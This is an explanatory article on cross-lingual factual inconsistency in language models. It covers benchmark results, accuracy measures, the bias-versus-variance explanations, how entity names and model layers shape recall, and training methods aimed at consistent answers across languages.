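# Why Language Models Answer the Same Question Differently in Different Languages, and What Local Experts Still Have to Check

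## What it means for a model to answer differently across languages

A large language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text and then produces text, including answers to questions. Most models accept questions in many languages, but the same model can answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. For example, in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025), several models correctly answered "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from, but failed when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

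That result dates from February 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. It comes from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of 802 questions about the cities, artists, athletes, landmarks, festivals and politicians of 13 countries. Each question exists in 13 languages, one for each country, so Aggarwal and colleagues could compare a model's errors in a country's own language with its errors in the other twelve. They tested 14 open models, whose files anyone can download, and no proprietary ones. The best, Llama-3-70B, erred on 2.36% of questions in the country's own language and 9.85% in the others. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, erred on about 35% and 66%. For example, Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it mistook the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

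*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual answers still shift with the language in four more recent open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models from different laboratories the same passages in English and in other languages, and had them always answer in English. Answers scored about 17% lower when the passage was in one of 16 target languages. The experiment tests how well models read a passage, so it is weak evidence about how they recall facts unaided. The size of the loss also depends heavily on the model. On the medical questions of *HealMed* (2026), five proprietary models scored only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in languages with less digital text.

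### How uneven text leads to uneven answers

A language model's training starts with predicting the next word in passages of text. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions are slightly better. Through these adjustments, the model learns facts that many passages repeat, and it may recall a fact most easily in the language of those passages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German. German websites mention this often, and websites in other languages hardly mention it. A model that answers correctly in German may therefore fail in Korean, unless training has linked the two languages well enough for the model to answer a Korean question with what it learned from German text.

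German is the source language of this fact because most of the text about it is in German. "Source language" can also mean the language in which a test question was first written, often English. Any other language in which the question is asked is a target language. To isolate the effect of language, researchers use parallel questions, which are identical except for the language. The drop in accuracy from source to target language is the cross-language gap. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. They found such gaps in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 and attribute them mostly to answers that vary more from one attempt to the next in the target language.

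Higher-resource languages, such as English, Spanish and Chinese, have a lot of digital text and labelled data (examples that people have marked with the right answer). Lower-resource languages, such as Swahili and Zulu, have little of either. Da Silva and Eicher point out that even a widely spoken language may have little good text online.

Papers also define "lower-resource" differently. *HealMed* counts levels 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 as lower-resource, which puts Thai in the same group as Zulu. Aggarwal and colleagues use three groups, with Arabic and Hindi in the middle one and Turkish and Ukrainian in the lowest. The label doesn't predict results very well. In Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark, Swahili and Turkish did about as well as the middle group, perhaps because they share the Latin alphabet with English. In da Silva and Eicher's reading experiment, the gap tended to widen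 as resources shrank, but Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese.

Once a model has learned from raw text, its developers train it further to shape how it responds. Safety training is the part of this that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a poison. Developers often supply pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the model towards the preferred one. The usual measure of success is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of declining. (Papers on the subject call it the attack success rate, and a lower figure is better.)

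Domain accuracy is a separate measure of how often a model's medical, legal or other specialist answers are correct for the person asking. A model could refuse to help with a poisoning in both English and Swahili and still tell a Swahili speaker the wrong dose of an ordinary medicine.

For either measure, researchers often use a language model to grade another model's answers. These graders also make mistakes. Piratla and colleagues checked their grader by hand and found that it made slightly more mistakes in languages other than English. Aggarwal and colleagues tried Llama-3-70B as a grader on an exercise with deliberately false premises. The expected answer was that Catherine the Great lives in India, but the grader corrected it to Russia.

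### Counting the same 100 answers

Suppose someone asks a model the same 100 questions, first in English and then in Swahili. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Wrong in English | 3 | 7 (4 with the same wrong answer) | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English and 75 in Swahili, a gap of 15 percentage points. This gap understates how many right answers someone loses by asking in Swahili. The model gets 18 questions right only in English and 3 right only in Swahili, and the gap subtracts the 3 from the 18.

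The carry-over rate looks only at the questions that the model answered correctly in English and gives the share that it also answered correctly in Swahili: 72 out of 90, or 80%. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, write it as a conditional probability. If E is the set of questions answered correctly in English and S the set answered correctly in Swahili, then

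carry-over rate = P(right in Swahili, given right in English) = |E ∩ S| / |E| = 72/90.

The transfer score has the same numerator, 72, but divides it by all 100 questions, which gives 72%. Agreement is the share of questions that get the same answer in both languages, whether right or wrong. Here it is 76%, from 72 shared right answers and 4 shared wrong ones.

*LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into the same four cells and computes both the carry-over rate and the transfer score from them, though under other names. These measures are easy to confuse because papers use the same terms differently. Goldman and colleagues call the carry-over rate the "transfer score" and the transfer score "overall success". Piratla and colleagues use "transfer score" in the sense given above, for the share right in both languages.

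The choice of measure matters most for weak models. If a model answers only 10 of the 100 questions correctly in English and gets the same 10 right in Swahili, its carry-over rate is 100% but its transfer score is 10%. A high carry-over rate therefore shows that the model keeps most of its correct English answers in the other language, but doesn't measure how many it had. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight open models judge 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages. Of the claims that the models judged correctly in English, they misjudged 15.7% in the other languages, a carry-over rate of about 84%.

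Agreement needs the most careful interpretation, because a model can give the same wrong answer in two languages. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) shows a small model, BLOOM-3b, completing a factual sentence with the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. A model can repeat a false statement that is common in its training text, or make the same plausible guess in several languages, such as naming a country's best-known university when asked where one of its lawyers studied. On multiple-choice tests, answers can also match by chance. With four options, two random guesses match a quarter of the time. Scores that reward equal performance across languages can also be high despite errors. For example, the "knowledge transferability score" of Aggarwal and colleagues gives full marks to a model that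 gets 20% of questions wrong in a country's own language and 20% wrong in the others.

A model may give the same correct answer in two languages without drawing on one shared piece of knowledge. Ifergan and colleagues changed a model's parameters so that it answered a question falsely in one language, then asked the same question in another. When the languages used different scripts, the false answer often did not appear in the second language, even though the two answers had matched before the change. The model had apparently stored the fact separately for each language. A developer who corrects an error in English therefore cannot assume that the answer in Arabic will also change.

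### Three reasons for differing answers

A model may give different answers in two languages because it has learned the fact but fails to produce it in one of them, because it never learned the fact, or because the right answer depends on the country. These causes need different remedies, but a score from a test of parallel questions does not show which one applies.

In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) give evidence that models hold facts they fail to produce. They asked a model in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. It wrongly answered the University of Buenos Aires when it worked through English, but gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata, when it chose to work through Spanish. Nobody had changed its parameters or let it search the web, so it must already have held the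 fact. On a set of such questions, accuracy rose from 38.4% with direct questioning to 59.3% when the model made 13 attempts, choosing a language to work through each time, and then settled on one answer. Some of that gain comes from trying more often, since 13 attempts in the language of the question reached 50.6%. But a single attempt in a language of the model's choice reached 53.1%, so changing the language improved accuracy even without repeated attempts.

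Ahmad and colleagues looked for the same thing inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true claims from false ones, and compared it with the model's own verdicts. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The verdicts of the smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic. The probe scored 0.871 on the Arabic claims using the same model's internal activity. That activity therefore contained most of the information the model needed to judge the Arabic claims well, but its verdicts did not use it.

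That was an extreme case. Across all eight models, the average gap between English and the other languages was 0.046. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.021 of it to this failure to produce facts the models had encoded, and 0.026 to facts they had not encoded. (The parts sum to 0.047 because of rounding.) Asking in a better way does not help with the second part, because the model needs more training text or a reliable document to consult. Some facts are missing in every language. Ifergan and colleagues tested four older models and found that on average they could produce 42.5% of the facts in at least one of 13 languages, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. Sharing across languages could at most have raised the best language to 42.5%. The models could not produce the other 57.5% in any of the languages, so when their answers about those facts differ between languages,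 they are only different guesses.

Third, a model may answer differently because the correct answer depends on the country, which is not a failure. The minimum age for buying alcohol, for example, is 21 in the United States and 18 in Britain. Rules on prescribing, employment and inheritance also vary. A test that counts agreement across languages as success would penalize a model for answering such questions correctly, and training a model to agree with its English answers could make it worse. The language of a question also doesn't reliably indicate the country, since Americans and Britons both ask in English, and Kenyans and Tanzanians both ask in Swahili. Qi and colleagues describe GeoMLAMA, a 2022 benchmark of everyday knowledge that varies by region. The best language for drawing out a model's knowledge of a country was often not the native one.

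### Early research

The first studies of this problem tested models that are now only of historical interest. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) had models fill in blanks in factual sentences in 23 languages. Accuracy stayed below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in some languages such as Yoruba. Of the facts the models recalled, they recalled almost half in only one language. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) extended the method to 53 languages and found a clear gap between English and languages such as Japanese and Thai. In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy by comparing how a model ranks all the candidate answers in two languages. In one family of models, a fivefold increase in size improved accuracy but raised consistency by only about 2 points. Their measure is still in use, for example in *PolyFact* (2026). *Better to Ask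 in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) turned to health, putting 1,134 questions from a health website to GPT-3.5 and using the same model to grade the answers. The model found 3 answers in English that contradicted the experts' reference answers, 5 in Spanish, 14 in Chinese and 47 in Hindi.

### Who would still have to check

Jin and colleagues also wanted three medical experts per batch of answers to check a sample of those grades. They advertised on recruitment platforms, social media and mailing lists, and found enough reviewers for English and Spanish, but only two for Chinese and one for Hindi, the language with the most contradictory answers.

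A local expert is a qualified professional who works in the user's language and under the rules that apply to the user. Because these experts have little time, it would be useful to know where a check in English could replace theirs. In the invented example, if training in English carried over perfectly, the model would also answer correctly in Swahili the 18 questions it had got right only in English. Those are the errors a local reviewer would most want to find, since nothing in the Swahili text marks them as wrong. Perfect carry-over would not help with questions the model also gets wrong in English, or with those whose right answer differs across borders. If training in English carried both refusals and facts over to every other language, which answers would still need a local check, and who would need to do it?

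## Facts written down in only one language

A fact that appears in only one language is a good test of carry-over, because a model has had little chance to learn it in any other. Besides Brad Pitt's German voice actor, Goldman and colleagues give the example of the Sarwadharma inscription, an artefact from 1269 found in eastern Java. Only the Indonesian Wikipedia has an article on it, and a language model gives far more detail about it in Indonesian than in Chinese or German.

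Goldman and colleagues built the benchmark ECLeKTic from questions about such facts. They started from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia and, in each of 12 languages, sampled 100 articles that had at least 100 views that year and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. A Gemini model drafted a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators then discarded questions about science and other general knowledge, and added context where a translation would have been ambiguous, such as changing "the supreme court" in a Hebrew question to "the Israeli supreme court". They kept 384 questions. With translations into the other 11 languages, which human checkers corrected, the benchmark has 4,608 items. Hindi is the source language of 64 questions and German of only 16, so a result for one pair of languages can be based on very few questions.

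A model has to answer from memory, without searching the web or reading a document. The design assumes that a subject with an article in only one Wikipedia is also rare in the training text of the other languages. This is only roughly true. For example, one question is about the founding year of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, which appears on plenty of English pages. Goldman and colleagues also built a second set of 964 questions from heavily read articles that had no counterpart in at least one of the 12 languages. The eight models they tested ranked in the same order on both sets but scored somewhat lower on the second.

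Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models, had a transfer score of 41.6% in February 2025. Its carry-over rate was 65%, counted here from the source language instead of English. By April 2025, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a transfer score of 52.6% and a carry-over rate of 77%.

Larger models recalled more facts but carried over nearly the same proportion of them. In the Qwen 2.5 family, which ranges from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the transfer score rose with almost every step in size. But the carry-over rate levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase added only about 7 percentage points.

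A shared script helped more than a shared language family. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried facts over well among the languages that use the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European languages in the set. The lowest transfer rate was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese. The rate also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi to the other languages but 59.6% from those languages to Hindi.

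### When the model has a document to read

Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. Its transfer score was 34.5% unaided and 35.3% with a general hint to use its knowledge from other languages. It rose to 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and to 47.4% when the prompt also gave the title of the Wikipedia article. With the passage itself in the prompt, still in the source language, the score was 94.3%. The model could therefore find an answer in one language and give it in another, and most of its failures came from recall. (The reading task was easy, since the answer stood in a short passage. Da Silva and Eicher found larger losses with harder ones.)

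A model with a search tool may find documents in several languages. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, along with the English article on the same subject. They asked about a recent fact that only the non-English article contained. The five models they class as closed-source, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the other language. The three open models, each with 8 billion parameters, scored 12 to 18 percentage points lower when the question was in English.

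The language of the question had a much stronger effect when the two articles disagreed. When Ki and colleagues put a false version of the fact in the English article, the models' answers tended to match the article in the language of the question. A search tool can therefore make up for a missing fact, but two people who ask in different languages may still get different answers from the same documents.

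### Two explanations for a wrong year

Piratla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research studied the harder case in which the model has to recall the fact, looking at how its answers vary when it gets the same question many times. Their main example is Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation that began in 1992 and has a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1992 with high confidence when they asked for the founding year in Hindi, but it often gave another year when they asked in Hebrew.

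A language model picks each word, or part of a word, partly at random, according to probabilities it computes, so its answers can differ between attempts. A single wrong answer is therefore not enough to tell what went wrong. Piratla and colleagues compare two hypotheses about the pattern of answers across attempts.

Under the bias hypothesis, the Hebrew answers centre on a different year from the Hindi ones. This would happen if the model could retrieve the fact only in Hindi, or if it did not recognise the name in Hebrew script and guessed. Under the variance hypothesis, the answers centre on 1992 in both languages but scatter more widely in Hebrew. Developers would probably have to change how they train models to fix bias, but asking the question several times and combining the answers could reduce variance.

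For Kreeda Bharti, the evidence favours variance. At the default settings, Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about 8 years. But one example is not enough to be sure, because a model with no information about Kreeda Bharti might still guess a year in the late twentieth century for an Indian sports organisation, and such guesses could average close to 1992 by chance. Piratla and colleagues therefore needed a test that worked on many questions, including those with non-numerical answers.

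### The mathematics of scattered answers

The test rests on a simple probability model. Piratla and colleagues first merge different wordings of the same answer, so that "Order of Santiago" and "ordre de Santiago" count as one candidate. Each candidate i has a score zᵢ, and a scale factor α determines how much the differences between scores matter:

P(answer i) = exp(α zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α zⱼ)

If α is large, almost every attempt produces the highest-scoring candidate. With a small α, the answers are spread over many candidates, though that one is still the most common.

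When the model gets the same question in a target language, the scores stay the same in the variance case and only the scale changes, usually to a smaller value. In the bias case, the scores themselves change, and a different candidate scores highest. Piratla and colleagues try to estimate π, the share of questions that belong to the variance case.

Majority voting distinguishes the variance case from the bias case. Suppose that in Hebrew the model gives the correct answer, 1992, with a probability of 50%, and nine other years share the remaining 50% equally. If the model makes ten attempts and the most frequent answer wins, the result is right about 91% of the time, because the wrong answers seldom coincide. But if 1985 has the 50% probability and 1992 is one of the other nine years, the same vote returns 1985 about 91% of the time. Voting therefore makes the Hebrew answer more likely to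 match the Hindi one in the variance case and less likely to match it in the bias case. Piratla and colleagues prove that, in general, as scatter decreases, the chance that the two languages give the same answer rises in the variance case and approaches zero in the bias case.

The probability model also makes a prediction about confidence, which here means the probability of the most likely answer. Let pₛ be the confidence in the source language and pₜ the confidence in the target language. Let m be the number of candidate answers, and let γ be the target scale divided by the source scale, a number between 0 and 1. In the variance case,

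pₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − pₛ)/pₛ)^γ).

With 10 candidates, a relative scale of 0.5 and a source confidence of 0.90, the first factor is √9 = 3 and the second is √(0.10/0.90) = 1/3. Their product is 1, so the target confidence is at least 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If the source confidence is 0.99 instead, the second factor falls to about 0.10 and the product to about 0.30, so the target confidence is at least about 0.77.

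At a source confidence of 0.90, with nine equally likely wrong answers, the right answer is 81 times as likely as each wrong one. Halving the scale takes the square root of these odds, so in the target language the right answer is only 9 times as likely as each wrong one, and its confidence falls to 0.50. This even spread is the worst case. If most of the remaining probability falls on one or two wrong answers, the target confidence is higher.

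So a model could give the right answer nine times out of ten in Hindi and only half the time in Hebrew, even though the same answer is the most likely in both. The guarantee also weakens as the number of candidates grows. With 100 candidates, a confidence of 0.99 in the source language guarantees only 0.50 in the target language. The formula concerns the most likely answer, which may be wrong in both languages.

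### Testing five models

Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each of five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Besides ECLeKTic, they used a variant of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The variant mixes languages within a question, so an English question may have one option in French and another in German.

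ECLeKTic answers are free text, so Piratla and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the distance between the average answer in the source language and the average answer in the target languages. The distance shrank steadily as they increased the number of answers in each average from one to ten. They counted a question as a case of variance if the distance with ten answers was about what one would expect between correct answers in different languages. By this measure, about 90% of ECLeKTic questions were cases of variance. The estimate was about 95% for the mixed-language MMLU questions, where they could compare the chosen options directly.

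Two other results support the variance account. As the formula predicts, the model's answers in the two languages agreed more often when it was more confident in the source language, and the gap almost disappeared at high confidence. Piratla and colleagues also looked separately at the 18% of ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, which a program can grade without a language model. After voting, the difference between source and target accuracy on these questions was no longer statistically significant for three of four models, though with so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

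The 90% figure is a share of all questions, including those the model already answered the same way in every language, so it does not mean that variance causes 90% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ECLeKTic was 67.7% in the source language and 58.9% in the target languages, a gap of about 9 percentage points. In principle, the remaining 10% of questions could account for most of that gap. The distance measure also averages over 11 target languages, so a consistent error in one of them could go unnoticed.

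But some apparent cases of bias are faults in the questions. One question asks about a music festival called Rock Basement, and the Chinese translation changed the name to "Rock Cellar". When Piratla and colleagues restored the name, the apparent bias went away.

### Adding five translations to the question

Piratla and colleagues tried another way to reduce scatter that needs only one answer from the model. They gave the model the question along with translations of it into up to five other languages. They left out translations in the source language's script so that the original spelling of a name could not serve as a hint. The table shows the results for ECLeKTic, with transfer scores in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

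| Model | Transfer score, question alone | Transfer score, five translations added | Gap, question alone | Gap, five translations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 45.3 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 55.6 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 32.5 | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 13.4 | 8.5 |

All five transfer scores rose. The gaps narrowed mainly because accuracy in the target languages improved, from 58.6% to 62.5% for GPT-5, for example. The source-language accuracies have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the remaining gaps of about 3 points could be partly noise. On MultiLoKo, another benchmark of local knowledge, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 65.2% to 68.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.1% to 63.3%, though this test used only questions first written in English.

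These gains are weaker evidence for variance than they appear, because a translation may help by containing a version of the name that the model recognises rather than by averaging out random errors. DeepSeek-R1 improved just as much, to 36.2%, when it translated the question into English before answering. This simpler method also helped the two Gemini models a little and slightly lowered the scores of the two GPT-5 models.

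The translations also came with the benchmark, where people had already checked them. A real product would have to produce five translations of a user's Hebrew question automatically, and mistakes like "Rock Cellar" would then end up in the prompt.

Translations do not help with every pair of languages. Piratla and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and Chinese as higher-resource languages and Hebrew and Indonesian as lower-resource ones. When they asked about English and Chinese facts in Hebrew or Indonesian, five translations raised GPT-5's score from 45.3% to 50.9%. But between Hebrew and Indonesian, the same method lowered GPT-5's score from 46.6% to 31.0% and GPT-5 mini's from 26.8% to 14.6%. Both Gemini models also lost a little, while DeepSeek-R1 gained. Piratla and colleagues describe their detailed results as consistent with the main finding, but the drops between Hebrew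 and Indonesian contradict it. Only 60 of the original 384 questions come from Hebrew and Indonesian, so the subset is small. Even so, adding translations is least reliable where both the fact and the question come from a lower-resource language.

### The limits of the variance account

Setting the temperature to zero made the answers consistent in two cases, but they were still wrong. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word, and at zero the model takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. For Kreeda Bharti, Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered 1986 every time. Lake Fucino in Italy was declared drained in 1878, but the answers were around 1875 at the normal temperature and always 1870 at zero.

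Choosing the most probable piece of text at each step does not always produce the most probable complete answer, particularly if the model writes out some reasoning first. Piratla and colleagues suspect that temperature zero changes this reasoning in ways the model handles badly, so they treat the steady wrong answer as a side effect of the setting and rely on voting instead. That is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion depend on the sampling method. Consistency is also a poor sign of accuracy, since someone who asked about Kreeda Bharti twice at temperature zero would get the wrong answer, 1986, both times.

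Piratla and colleagues limit their claim to the languages in their datasets and others that are well represented in training text. ECLeKTic's 12 languages include Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian but no African language. A model trained on very little text in a language may not understand the question, and its answers would then not centre on the right one, however many times the question was repeated. The 90% estimate can't be applied to Yoruba or Zulu without new tests.

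The earlier experiment by Diskind and colleagues also suggests that variance is only part of the explanation. Repeated attempts helped more when the model could choose a language for each one than when it always worked in the language of the question. More attempts in the original language might have narrowed that difference, but the result suggests that the model can recall a fact more easily in some languages than in others.

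### Names that the model does not match

Piratla and colleagues do not know why answers are less steady in the target language, but one of their experiments points to names. They put the names in translated ECLeKTic questions back into the source language. A Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti, for instance, would have the name in Hindi script. This change alone recovered 60–70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost between source and target languages, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

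Across ECLeKTic, the number of languages in which a name appears online was a poor guide to the number in which the model answered correctly, so the pattern can't be explained simply by the models never having seen the names in the other languages. For example, Piratla and colleagues found the name of Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet in almost every language the model correctly answered a question about which part of a goddess's body fell there.

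Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 open models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris", they checked whether a model could translate "France" and "Paris" between two languages, and whether it could recall the fact in both. Models recalled facts more consistently between languages when they translated the names well. The correlation was above 0.7 for the name in the question (France) and above 0.5 for the name in the answer (Paris).

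Part of this correlation is built into the test, because both translating "Paris" and recalling it require the model to write the name in the target language. Liu and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they put the English name of the subject into the question. Accuracy and consistency both improved substantially, especially in models trained mainly on English. This agrees with the borrowed-name experiment, although these models are much smaller, with at most 13 billion parameters.

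### Where inside the model the answer goes wrong

A language model represents text as numbers, which it transforms through a series of layers. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can read off a provisional answer after each layer and see where it changes. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) found that most layers represent concepts in a form that does not depend on the language, and only the final layers convert them into a particular language. Errors often arose during this conversion, even for facts that the model gave correctly in other languages. Adding a shortcut that bypassed the computations in the final layers improved both accuracy and consistency, which suggests that the model already had the right answer before those layers.

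Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found a similar weak point with a different method. They took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the name with its equivalent in another language, such as Arabic or Tamil. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, predictions for the two versions became more consistent from the middle layers onwards, but there was a bottleneck in the last layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, consistency declined through the layers and did not recover.

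Ai and colleagues used sentences that were in English except for the name, so the model did not have to translate its answer. The last layers may therefore cause problems even when the answer should be in English. Alternatively, an Arabic name may make an Arabic answer more likely, and their measure would count that answer as inconsistent even if it was correct.

These findings are compatible with the variance hypothesis, which describes the pattern of a model's answers but not its cause. A fault in the final layers might lower the score of the right answer without raising a wrong one above it. Repeated answers would then scatter around the right one, as the hypothesis predicts. A more serious fault would put a wrong answer first and produce bias. Similarly, a model could give scattered answers when it recognises a name only weakly, and a guess unrelated to the fact when it does not recognise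 the name at all.

The studies disagree about how often facts are missing in the target language. Ahmad and colleagues attributed slightly more than half of the gap they measured to information the models had not encoded. Ifergan and colleagues found that models often stored the same fact separately for languages with different scripts. Both results fit the bias hypothesis better, but they come from open models, many of them small or old. Piratla and colleagues mostly tested large commercial models, whose layers outside researchers cannot inspect. Larger models may connect their languages better, so that less of the remaining gap is due to bias.

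### The gap in 2026

Newer models score very high on general knowledge in many languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU, a version of the MMLU test in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The earlier Claude Fable 5 averaged 93.6%, Claude Opus 5 92.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 89.0%. On MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%.

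Anthropic does not report the English score separately, so the exact gap between English and the other languages is unknown, but the average sets an upper limit. Even if Fable 5.1 had answered every English question correctly, its average in the other languages would still be about 94%, so the average gap on this test is at most about 6 percentage points. It is probably smaller, since a perfect English score is unlikely.

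Individual languages could be much further behind than the average. If the model scored 80% in three languages and 95% in the other 39, the average would still be about 94%. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

A high score on Global MMLU also does not show that a model can recall facts documented in only one language, because MMLU mostly covers academic subjects that textbooks and websites explain in many languages. The system card has no ECLeKTic result. Piratla and colleagues measured ECLeKTic gaps of 6.0 points for GPT-5 and 8.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models date from 2025, and the gap for the best current models may well be smaller.

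INCLUDE tests local knowledge more directly. Its questions come from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages and were written in those languages, not translated from English. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE, which means it got nearly one in ten questions wrong. Its reported score on Global MMLU was 93.2%, but the two tests use different questions and languages, so the 2.7-point difference doesn't measure a gap between languages.

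## Training models to give the same answer in every language

If a model recalls a fact in some languages but not in others, training that makes its recall more reliable may fix the problem without teaching it new facts. *PolyFact*, which a team at University College London published in June 2026, compares several kinds of this training on the same questions.

The team took its facts from Wikidata, a public database of short factual statements, such as who designed a building. A language model turned each fact into a four-option multiple-choice question, with parallel versions in 12 languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, French, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, German, Japanese and Swahili. The team then discarded about 40% of the 100,000 candidates, including every question about genre or place of birth, where more than one answer was often defensible. Of the remaining 58,807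 facts, it set aside 2,039 for testing.

The wrong options also had to be replaced. In the first version, a simple program that ignored the questions and picked whichever option was most often right elsewhere in the dataset scored 70%. A model that had learned this shortcut would have looked very consistent, because the shortcut works in any language. With new wrong options, the program scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

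The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models: OLMo 2, which had already been trained mostly on English text, and Qwen 2.5, which had been trained on many languages. Both date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

### Training on right answers

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on questions paired with their correct answers, which makes those answers more probable. The training covers all 12 languages, but nothing in it links the Swahili version of a question to the English one.

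The team's own method, a form of reinforcement learning, links answers across languages. The model answers the same question eight times in each of 12 languages, 96 answers in all. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns 0, and anything that is not among the options earns −0.5. The model gets a bonus point when it is right in all 12 languages at once. The procedure then compares each reward with the average for that question across all languages and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

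Suppose the answers are right in nine languages and wrong in three. Leaving out the bonus, the average reward is 0.75, so each right answer is 0.25 above it and each wrong one 0.75 below. The three languages with wrong answers therefore get the strongest corrections. If all 96 answers earn the same reward, the model isn't updated, so training concentrates on facts the model recalls only some of the time.

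### Training on agreement

Direct consistency optimisation needs no right answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, take the probability that the model gives each option in one language and multiply it by the probability of the same option in the other. In Swahili, for example, the training target is

target(answer) ∝ P(answer in Swahili) × P(answer in English)^β,

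where β determines how closely Swahili follows English. A matching formula, with its own β, gives the English target.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the only options are Canberra and Sydney, and β = 1. In English the model gives Canberra 80% and Sydney 20%, while in Swahili it gives Canberra 40% and Sydney 60%. Multiplying each city's two probabilities gives 0.32 for Canberra and 0.12 for Sydney, or 73% and 27% after rescaling to total 100%. Canberra is now the more likely answer in both languages, because the model favoured Canberra more strongly in English than it favoured Sydney in Swahili.

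This helps accuracy only if models tend to be more certain when they are right. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options. Entropy averaged 0.41 on questions the model answered correctly and 0.98 on the others.

The choice of β matters when one language is much weaker than the other. When Liu and colleagues trained English and Swahili with equal weights, Swahili accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points but English accuracy fell by 4.8. When they made Swahili follow English closely (β = 10) and English follow Swahili only slightly (β = 0.1), Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points and English accuracy did not fall.

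*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) always uses English as the reference language. The model answers each question many times in English, and the answer most consistent with the rest becomes the reference. In every other language, the method marks the model's answer closest to this reference as preferred and the most different one as rejected. It then trains the model on these pairs, much as safety training does.

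Finally, the London team tried continued pretraining, in which a model goes back to predicting the next word. The training text, about 235 million tokens (words or parts of words), contained no questions and consisted mainly of TED talks with their translations side by side.

### No method was best on every measure

The table gives the results in per cent. The free-form column shows the average over seven of the training languages on KLAR, a separate test in which the model writes the answer itself.

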